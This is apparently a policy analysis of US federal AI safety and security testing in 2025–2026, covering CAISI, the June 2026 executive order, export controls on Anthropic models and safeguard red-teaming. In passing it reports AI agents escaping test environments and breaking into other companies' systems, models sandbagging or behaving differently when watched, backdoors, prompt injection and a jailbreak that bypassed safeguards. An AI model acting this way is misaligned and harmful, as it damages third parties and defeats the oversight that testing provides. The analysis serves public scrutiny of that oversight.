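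People with opposite sympathies agreed that much had survived. Carson, whose group had lobbied for the institute, welcomed a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in a statement quoted in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. MRC Free Speech America, a conservative group that wanted the institute gone, complained in *Initiative #7* (2025) that the administration had "simply rebranded" the institute instead of dismantling it. Both were judging only a name and a list of tasks. Carson also had a motive to praise a decision he hoped to influence, but the conservative group had no motive to exaggerate how much of Biden's institute was left.

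Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had more evidence to draw on by January 2026, when CAISI had already published a study of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. He said at a House hearing that CAISI and its predecessor performed "many of the same functions", and that it was unhealthy for each administration to "spin up a brand new agency" for a job that needed continuity. *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan* (Lima-Strong, 2026) includes his exchange with Kratsios. Obernolte asked whether Congress should write the center into law. Kratsios called it "a very important part of the larger AI agenda" and then returned to the need for good standards. MeriTalk interpreted this as agreement, which slightly overstates his answer.

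The six tasks have hardly changed since. At the end of September 2026, Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), and the center got its third name in sixteen months. In November, NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* still gave the June 2025 mandate almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Officials had rewritten the page after the Hugging Face break-in but had not added a task about models that act without instructions.

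### Whether security testing is safety testing

The view that federal AI safety work went on as national security depends both on the work having formally continued and on the search for security threats making models safer in general. The second condition holds for a large class of dangers.

If a model cannot break into a well-defended server even when testers give it good tools and plenty of help, a criminal is unlikely to manage it with that model, and the model is unlikely to manage it unprompted. The test therefore gives evidence about both misuse and loss of control, even if the testers don't know how the model tends to behave. Similarly, a model that cannot design a dangerous pathogen when an expert asks it to will not do so by accident. Testing for either risk also requires many of the same resources, including early access to the model, an isolated computer environment and people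 who know how to get the most out of an AI agent.

This reasoning depends on the test showing the model's full ability. Testers may run out of time, as the American and British institutes admitted in 2024, or the model may deliberately underperform. A bigger problem is that when a model does break into the server, its operators still need to know whether it would ever do so unasked, and they can't learn that from a test that asks it to. In the July 2026 episode, for example, a hacking test could have shown that agents like OpenAI's had the skill to attack another company. To learn that they might do it without being told to, someone would have had to give them an ordinary task and watch.

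The remedies also differ. A developer worried about criminals can check customers' identities, filter requests for exploits and guard the model's weights. Those measures do little to stop an honest customer's agent from going beyond its instructions.

Lutnick's tasks mostly concern what a person could do with a model. The phrase "covert, malicious behavior" appears only in the task about adversaries' systems. It is reasonable to worry that a foreign developer has planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves. But an American model could also behave well under observation and differently elsewhere because of an unintended flaw in its training. The introduction to the six tasks leaves some room for this, since it refers to finding "vulnerabilities and threats within systems developed in the U.S. and abroad".

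In June 2025, the word "demonstrable" favored hacking and biology, where testers can count the tasks a model completes, over loss of control, for which there were fewer convincing demonstrations. After July 2026, that is a poor reason to leave out loss of control, because an agent that has broken out of its test environment has demonstrated the risk. The words "such as" also mean that the three named risks were only examples, so CAISI could have tested American agents for this kind of behavior without any change to its mandate.

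NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment page, described the center's plans in December 2025. They included work on jailbreaks, on attacking whole agent systems by hand and automatically, and on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. Staff also planned to work on detecting planted backdoors, and some of the methods for that might also reveal hidden behavior that nobody planted. The capability tests covered hacking, chemistry and biology, and there was a project to measure foreign political bias. The page did not mention agents that deceive or disobey their operators of their own accord. The center has encountered related behavior, though, since its research blog has a post called "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations".

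National security officials have their own reasons to care about control, because a commander has no use for a system that ignores orders. In June 2026 Trump told the national security agencies to ensure that any AI they adopted was designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service. That is close to a definition of a safe model, but the instruction applies to the systems those agencies use, not to agents that developers sell to the public. Some safety advocates have moved towards the same institutions. That month the nonprofit Center for AI Safety set up a Frontier Security Institute to connect AI developers with the national security establishment, according to its *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026). The institute's founders evidently think AI safety and national security overlap, although they would also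 have had reason to choose a field that federal officials were paying attention to.

Others expected the change of emphasis to have drawbacks. The Center for AI Policy warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus" in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), written when Britain renamed its institute. Carvão and colleagues granted that a security approach is easier to measure but thought it might miss long-term and catastrophic risks. They had also analyzed the 10,068 public comments on the planned AI Action Plan and found that close to 94 percent of civil society respondents focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety. The commenters are not a random sample of the public, and their preferences do not settle which tests work, but the figure makes it harder to present the new priorities as what the public had asked for.

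In July 2026 the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service described "an apparent shift in focus" from AI safety under Biden's order to AI security. It saw Trump's cybersecurity order of June 2026 as continuing the shift, but noted that both administrations relied mostly on voluntary evaluations and partnerships with companies. Its account fits the two presidents' orders but exaggerates the difference between their testing bodies. Biden's institute had published no tests of alignment, and CAISI's remit under Trump covered misuse of models as well as attacks on them.

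Congress may make the new emphasis permanent. A June 2026 text of Obernolte's bill (House Science Committee, 2026) would create a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" to measure AI risks, "including national security risks and economic security risks". The word "including" would again allow the director to examine other risks.

### What to expect if the defenders are right

If the work went on as national security, CAISI should have kept examining American frontier models before their release, at least those from the two companies that signed up in 2024, and its tests should have become harder as the models improved. Its mandate also let it study Chinese models, which was easier because it annoyed no American company and suited the administration's interest in competition. If CAISI had spent most of its effort on Chinese models, the defenders' claim that it kept testing for real dangers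 would look weak.

Its researchers should have produced useful work on jailbreaks, hijacked agents and methods of measurement. A lack of alignment research would be a problem for the broad claim that security work is safety work under another name, but not for the narrower claim that the administration kept the tests for weapons and hacking. If the broad claim is right, by the end of 2026 there should be federal tests of what American AI agents do when nobody has told them to cause harm.

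Published results are a less reliable guide to how much work continued. Officials have good reason not to publish methods for getting a model to help build a weapon, so there could be few public reports whether a secret program was active or idle. An active program should still have some visible effect on the companies, such as a developer fixing a flaw that CAISI had found or delaying a model's release until it had fixed the flaw.

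## The view that Washington returned to oversight in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic took two new models offline after the Commerce Department restricted who could use them, and OpenAI delayed the general release of one of its own at the White House's request. These events strengthened a view, circulating since May, that Washington was overseeing AI again after a year of retreat.

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* described new testing agreements with three companies as "a sharp change" from fast innovation without guardrails. In June, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* said that Trump had "changed his tune". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June 2 executive order instead presents the order as the latest in a line of measures that began with ending Biden's "overreaching and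 harmful AI policies".

Others did not consider this change a return to oversight because, in their view, officials had gained influence over which models companies release, and to whom, without building a safety program to guide its use. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) warned that a government unwilling to consider broader safety rules might be left with "one-off, private directives". *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) noted that Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein titled their analysis of the order for the legal site Lawfare "AI Governance by Phone Call".

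The disagreement is about what counts as oversight. In the summer of 2026, federal officials were better able to stop a release that worried them than at any time under Biden. But there is much less evidence of oversight if the term means that developers know the standard in advance and that officials apply it to all of them.

### Mythos and the origins of the June order

Much of the change followed from what the models could do. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), its Mythos 5 model finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled experts. Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, who use it to defend their own systems. It sold the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with much stronger safeguards. Anthropic is describing its own product, but when officials later stepped in over an OpenAI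 model, a person familiar with the matter explained to Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, so the release cannot have prompted it. But officials had a good idea of what was coming. At the end of June, Anthropic wrote that it had spent ten weeks working with the White House, the Treasury, Commerce and the security agencies on the approach behind the order, so those talks would have begun in the second half of April. Government testers also helped attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch.

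In early May, reporters learned that the administration was considering "pre-clearance" of new models, meaning government approval before release. On May 22 Politico published a leaked draft of the order, which was almost identical to the final text, according to Pompilio. Before and after the leak, officials fought over how restrictive and how mandatory the program should be, which delayed the order for weeks, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Those who wanted a compulsory program evidently lost. The dispute is evidence against the White House's account of smooth continuity, since an administration continuing its existing policy would have had less to fight about.

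### What Trump ordered on June 2

Most of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is about defending computer systems. Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse where agencies and companies would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. He also told the Department of Homeland Security to help organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for defense. The rest of the program follows from the idea that defenders should get to use a model first, since a model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the owner.

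Section 3 sets out the review of new models. It works in four steps:

1. The Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and a threshold on it. They consult NIST and several White House officials.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on passes the threshold. The NSA director decides, after consulting other officials, and a model that passes is a "covered frontier model".
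3. The developer can give the government access to that model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality and intellectual property protect what the government sees.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.

The 30 days are a maximum, and they end at the release to partners, not the public release. Trump set no minimum period between the two releases. He also did not say what should happen if the government's testers find something alarming. The order does not require a developer to fix a flaw or to wait until officials are satisfied.

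This gives the government more than Biden's order did in one respect, because Trump invited companies to hand over the model itself, not only the results of their own tests. But Biden's reporting rule was compulsory and covered more kinds of danger. Trump's threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that is mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model even if it were excellent at designing pathogens or deceived its operators.

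The Congressional Research Service pointed to other gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, since doing so could bring more probing questions about their training data and how they build their models. The review might also be too short to find the risks. Trump provided no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically asked for any to run the clearinghouse.

The last clause of section 3 provides that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Legally, this only stops officials from using section 3 as the basis for a licensing system, though supporters of light regulation could read it as a broader promise. Officials keep their powers under other statutes, and section 5 expressly preserves every department's existing legal authority. Commerce Secretary Lutnick used some of that authority ten days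 later.

### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. A Bloomberg story in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), adds that Lutnick demanded a license application for any exception and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

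The law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds for the controls in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce inform a company that it needs a license because foreign military intelligence services might obtain its product. Commerce often gives this notice in private "is-informed" letters to chip companies that sell to China.

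Using one against an AI model was new in several ways. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give Commerce power over such remote access. The military intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, while Lutnick's requirement applied to every foreigner.

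A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), Rep. Liccardo's office asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review of the directive and that letters of its kind do not need one.

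It is harder to establish whether the government had a good technical reason. Reuters saw the letter, and its story, published by iTnews as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, quotes the warning that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might obtain the models. The quoted warning describes a risk but gives no evidence for it. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, whose prompts had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

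Anthropic replied that the Amazon technique had exposed nothing special. It said that when it repeated the work with weaker models, several found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government could have checked these specific claims. Kessler gave no technical details when he told Congress that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and that CAISI was responsible for such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers had tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

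Both could be true, since an official might accept that a safeguard is very good and still refuse to give foreigners access to a model this capable at hacking. It is still odd that the government helped test Fable's safeguards for weeks before the launch and then, because of another company's report, restricted the model three days after it went on sale. If the testers had found Fable safe enough, the secretary they worked for did not treat their finding as decisive.

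On June 26 Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter for requests and answers. It blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint testing.

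Federal pressure made a developer change a safeguard. Whether the change made anyone much safer depends on whose account of the Amazon report is right. No agreed scale existed for judging how severe a jailbreak was, so the government had no public standard for when to act and Anthropic had none to meet. Anthropic began drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026) reported criticism of the directive from both supporters and opponents of AI regulation. Anthropic was among the supporters, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

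### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI, without issuing a directive, to give GPT-5.6 to a small set of partners before any wider release. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Kratsios, who runs the science office, had wanted eleven months earlier to leave evaluations largely to industry.

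OpenAI began the limited release on June 26. The company said in its announcement that it had shared the list of partners with the government, and that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept good tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. Quartz (2026) reported that there were 20 partners and quoted a memo in which chief executive Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Lutnick told Altman that he wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

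CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 the company announced that GPT-5.6 would go on general release two days later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported this as a green light from the administration. A White House official objected to that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

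The GPT-5.6 release roughly followed the pattern of section 3, weeks before the agencies' deadline for having the program ready. Officials saw the model early and had a say in who could use it first. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process". This is better evidence of a return to oversight than the Anthropic episode, because the testing came before the general release and nobody had to withdraw a product. But approving individual customers goes well beyond finding out what a model can do, and Biden's officials had no program for it.

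### How voluntary the system is

The White House official was right about the law. No company has to join the program under Order 14409, and officials cited no legal power when they asked OpenAI to wait. But it is unclear what would happen to a company that refused.

At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera praised Anthropic's cooperation but doubted that the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. That threat makes participation less voluntary. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* called the developers "voluntold". Senator Cruz had used the same joke against Biden's arrangements, with less reason, since Biden's testers were not backed by a comparable threat.

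Fear of export controls cannot explain all of OpenAI's cooperation, because according to Axios' source the company was already working with the administration on GPT-5.6 before Anthropic's models went offline. Companies also benefit from early review, which gives them expert testers and some protection from blame if a model later causes harm. The threat is also weaker than it sounds, because a court may find that Commerce exceeded its powers. Export controls restrict access by foreigners, so a company that can check users' nationality could in principle keep serving Americans. No frontier developer is publicly known to have refused to take part yet, so it is unclear what would happen to one that did.

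"Voluntary" therefore describes the decision to join the program fairly well, but not the decision to release a model that worries senior officials. Such pressure still isn't a legal duty in the sense used for Biden's reporting rule. Under a legal duty, a developer and its competitors know what it must do, whereas here a company learns what the government wants when an official calls or writes. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the hearing that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

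Kessler told another member that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Discretion has some merit, because rules take months or years to write, while a criminal can exploit a capable model within days of its release. Lutnick acted quickly and reversed himself in less than three weeks, which Congress could hardly have done. But quick decisions need good technical advice, and the Anthropic episode gives little confidence that the advice determined the decision.

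### Break-ins and an unpublished framework

In the weeks before the agencies' August 1 deadline for designing the review program, people began discussing a different kind of danger. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Then, in late July, Anthropic said that some of its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed a case of its own in the first week of August.

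These incidents are a problem for a program built around a hacking benchmark and trusted partners. The developers themselves were using the models, so choosing customers carefully would not have helped, and a benchmark of hacking skill does not measure whether a model stays inside its test environment.

On August 3 a White House official said that the framework was final. Reuters described it as a set of voluntary tests of hacking capabilities and reported that the official did not say what measures the government would use or how it would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). There was no sign that the final framework included tests of what agents do unprompted. There was little time to add them after the incidents, and the text could contain them without outsiders knowing.

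The framework's benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and the framework itself is unclassified but not public, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the next day's White House meeting also included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies, and that the White House had no plans to publish the text. CBS News (2026) reported on September 10 that it was still unpublished.

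Classifying the benchmark is defensible, because developers could train their models to do well or badly on questions they had seen, and the tasks might reveal which attacks the government fears most. Keeping the rules secret is harder to justify. A startup that wants early access to a powerful model, or a bank that hopes to become a trusted partner, could read how officials choose without learning anything useful to an attacker. Critics told Nolan that Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race. Representative Lori Trahan, who is sponsoring a bill on the subject, argued that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

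*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), an October proposal by Mingyan Liu for the Federation of American Scientists, tries to meet these objections without making the classified material public. It calls the June order "a significant shift" but objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider could catch a mistake. The order actually has the Treasury and Homeland Security develop the benchmark with the NSA, but the NSA is the strongest technical body of the three, and its director makes the final decision.

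Liu's remedy is to bring in federally funded research and development centers, which are nonprofit organizations that do technical work for a government sponsor. Her four candidates are centers at MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The Defense Department would designate some of them as outside assessors of the evaluation standards, but federal officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organization does.

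The four centers already have secure buildings, suitable staff and defense contracts, so the delay and cost should be tolerable. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on AI developers for money, but they do rely on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and might hesitate to embarrass it. Published criteria for partners would probably do more good, because any organization that officials rejected could compare itself with those they accepted. Neither change would address the range of risks or a commerce secretary who acts outside the framework.

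### The September accord

A week after his speech to the United Nations, Trump invited the heads of the leading AI companies to the White House and signed a safety accord with them. Mascellino counted six companies in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as participants in the September 29 meeting.

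The companies promised four layers of controls and audits for their frontier models, which press accounts describe as internal controls, internal and external audits, and oversight by company boards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also mentions protections against unintended access to systems. If that refers to AI agents breaking into systems without authorization, the accord addresses the summer's incidents more directly than the June order does. At the same event, the companies also gained Trump's backing for a rapid expansion of data centers despite local opposition.

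The accord has no legal force, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) quotes a description of it as "almost like a constitution", which overstates its legal weight. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reported that the signatories did not rule out putting the commitments into law, and Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering it.

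Outside auditors could help if they can examine models in depth and publish what they find. A company that promises an audit and then refuses one also risks public embarrassment. But the companies are responsible for these audits, and none of the reported commitments gives a federal agency the power to order one or act on its findings. In the same month that the president dismissed existential risk from AI as a hoax, he put his name to independent audits of it. So far, this is little more than a change in what he was willing to support publicly.

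### The Super Intelligence order and Force

The same day, Trump signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), which made "Super Intelligence" the government's term for AI. The order also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The definition, due at the end of November, could eventually matter more than the name, because a definition's wording often decides which products a later rule covers. The order itself added no test or duty.

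Trump had also spoken of a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. News of a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, came on October 4. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice President Vance among its members. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) links it to the previous week's meeting of company leaders. It is unclear whether the Force is the ten-person board or a separate body.

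According to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the Force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. This is a much broader group than the companies that saw the August framework. Such consultation is unusual for an intelligence chief, whose agencies normally work out of public view. With the NSA director deciding which models need review and Clayton leading the Force, intelligence officials now hold two of the most important positions in federal AI policy. They are well placed to judge what foreign spies might do with a model. The announcement gave the Force no reported power to inspect a model or delay its release.

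## Did federal testing of American frontier models continue?

Federal testing of American frontier models continued through 2025 and expanded to more companies in 2026. The clearest evidence comes from spring 2025, when the US AI Safety Institute seemed most likely to disappear. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the American and British institutes each tested several versions of the safeguards on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before the models were released. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, so federal staff were attacking an unreleased American model's safeguards within about three months of Vance's Paris speech, while their own jobs were in doubt.

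It is harder to tell how much testing there was and what it found. Most of what the public knows about the later tests comes from the companies.

### From two companies to five

From August 2024 until May 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers with announced testing agreements. CAISI then added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had also renegotiated the two older agreements to match Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that both partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding).

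Some rewriting was unavoidable, since in 2024 NIST had presented the tests as building on the Biden administration's work. NIST had also promised research "across a range of risk areas" and feedback on possible safety improvements. The 2026 announcement is almost entirely about security, and NIST did not explain there which terms had changed. Hacking and biology, the main dangers the institute tested for in 2024, both count as national security risks, so the new wording may have made little practical difference. But it gives CAISI less reason to raise other problems with a developer.

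In late June, *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a New York Times report that the administration was pressing Meta, the last holdout among major American developers, to submit its models for review. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) described OpenAI, Google and others as already submitting theirs. The quotation in Hale's title suggests that a deal was close, but it is unclear whether Meta signed. Meta attended the August meeting on the June order's framework and took part in the September accord, but neither is a testing agreement with CAISI. Its absence from testing would matter most if it again published a model's weights, as it did with Llama 3.1, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

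### What a developer agrees to

Like the 2024 agreements, the current ones cover joint research and testing before and after release. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. NIST says developers "frequently" hand over versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards.

An ordinary chatbot refuses most requests for help with a weapon, so testing it mainly measures how well it refuses. Turning the safeguards off lets testers measure what the model knows and can do, which is roughly what a criminal could get from it with a good jailbreak, or a foreign spy by stealing the weights. Classified settings let weapons experts use secret information that they may need to judge whether a model's answer is dangerously accurate. They cannot type that information into a company's ordinary servers.

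NIST's announcement mentions no power to delay a release, no minimum testing time and no duty to fix what testers find. The agreements support "voluntary product improvements". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) confirms that the government asked for that model's limited preview, but the request came from the White House, not CAISI. An agreement gives officials information about a model, but acting on it is left to the developer or to another part of the government with powers that CAISI lacks.

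### From early access to a repair

The most detailed public account of a federal test concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer and can use websites where its user has logged in. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the work took place in July 2025. CAISI used early access to learn how the system fitted together, and then its team of specialists in cybersecurity and AI agents attacked the released version.

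The team found two previously unknown security flaws. At first they thought OpenAI's other protections made both flaws useless to an attacker. After more analysis, they built an attack that worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

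The testers' first conclusion was wrong, and a shorter test might have ended there, which is a good practical reason to give testers time. Early access helped the CAISI team understand the system, but the product they broke into was already on sale, and customers were using it before anyone found the flaws.

The work on Anthropic's safeguards was more like a long collaboration. Anthropic gave the government testers early prototypes of its classifiers, documents on how these filters worked, a record of known weaknesses, and the scores the filters gave each attempted attack. It also provided models with different levels of protection, so the testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and refine it against stronger defenses. At the busiest times, the two sides were in contact every day.

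Anthropic reported that the testers found several kinds of weakness, some before release and some after. These included universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests with little adjustment. Anthropic patched some weaknesses individually, but after one universal jailbreak it redesigned the structure of its safeguards, because patching that one attack would have left the system open to similar ones.

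The American share of this work is clearer for OpenAI than for Anthropic, which credits "government red-teamers" from the two countries without separating them. OpenAI says that CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, while the British institute tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The British testers filed more than a dozen detailed reports and met OpenAI's staff about once a week. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) attributes the improvements at both companies to CAISI's research and evaluations, done in partnership with the British. This is fair for the ChatGPT Agent flaws but gives CAISI too much credit for OpenAI's biological safeguards, because OpenAI describes that work as a collaboration with the British institute alone.

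### Nuclear tests and the TRAINS taskforce

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Claude for nuclear risks in April 2024. Its staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment. Anthropic considers such risks hard for a company to assess alone because much information about nuclear weapons is sensitive.

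In 2025 NNSA and Anthropic moved from testing to building a classifier. NNSA listed signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic. Anthropic then built the classifier from the list. Because Anthropic could not share its users' conversations and NNSA could not reveal its secrets, they tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts. It caught 94.8 percent of the harmful ones, raised no false alarms and was right 96.2 percent of the time overall.

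Those three figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. Among real users the proportion is tiny, so even a low rate of false alarms would produce many more false alarms than real finds. When Anthropic ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, it flagged some innocent conversations about news from the Middle East. A further step, which looks at several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running.

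The NNSA work started under Biden and produced its most useful result under Trump. It may have had an easier time than the AI Safety Institute because NNSA is an established weapons agency, and no administration is likely to question its interest in nuclear secrets. Anthropic said it would share the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

The interagency TRAINS taskforce also survived the change of president. In May 2026 NIST described it as a group of experts convened by CAISI who "regularly provide feedback", and added that evaluators from across government may join the tests. That is close to the role the institute gave it in November 2024. NIST did not report how many joint tests the taskforce had run or what they found.

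### More than 40 evaluations

In the same announcement, NIST wrote that CAISI had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", including some on advanced models that were still unreleased. The count is the center's own, and NIST did not publish a list of the evaluations.

The forty evaluations may include tests before release, assessments after release and "other research", since the preceding sentence in the announcement covers all three. NIST did not give a starting date, so the count might also include the two tests of late 2024, which the center ran under its old name. The context suggests that the count refers to American models tested under agreements, but does not clearly exclude Chinese ones. The evaluations may also cover fewer than forty models. Anthropic gave the testers several versions of one set of safeguards, and CAISI may have counted each round of testing separately.

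On any of these readings, CAISI was busy. If the count began with the first agreements in August 2024, the center averaged about two evaluations a month, though it had published only two by the end of that year. Testing unreleased models is also valuable because a model can do damage while its developer is still working on it, as became obvious in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and did damage.

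Outsiders can identify only a few of the 40. Developers sometimes report federal tests in a system card, a document that describes a new model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), for example, includes a hacking evaluation by CAISI. The table lists the federal tests of American models since January 2025 with some public account, including three from after the announcement or around the same time.

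| Model or product | Period | What federal testers examined | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 2025 | Safeguards against misuse | Types of weakness and repairs, without scores (Anthropic) |
| ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | Security of the product | Two flaws, one success rate and the time to a fix (OpenAI) |
| Claude models | 2024–2025 | Nuclear weapons risks (NNSA) | Scores for the filter, but not for the models (Anthropic) |
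| GPT-5.5 | By April 2026 | Hacking ability | A section in the system card (OpenAI) |
| Fable 5 | May and June 2026 | Safeguards against misuse | Anthropic's summary of the testers' opinion |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Unclear | An official's statement that CAISI handles such assessments |
| GPT-5.6 | June and July 2026 | Unclear | Press reports that CAISI had tested it |

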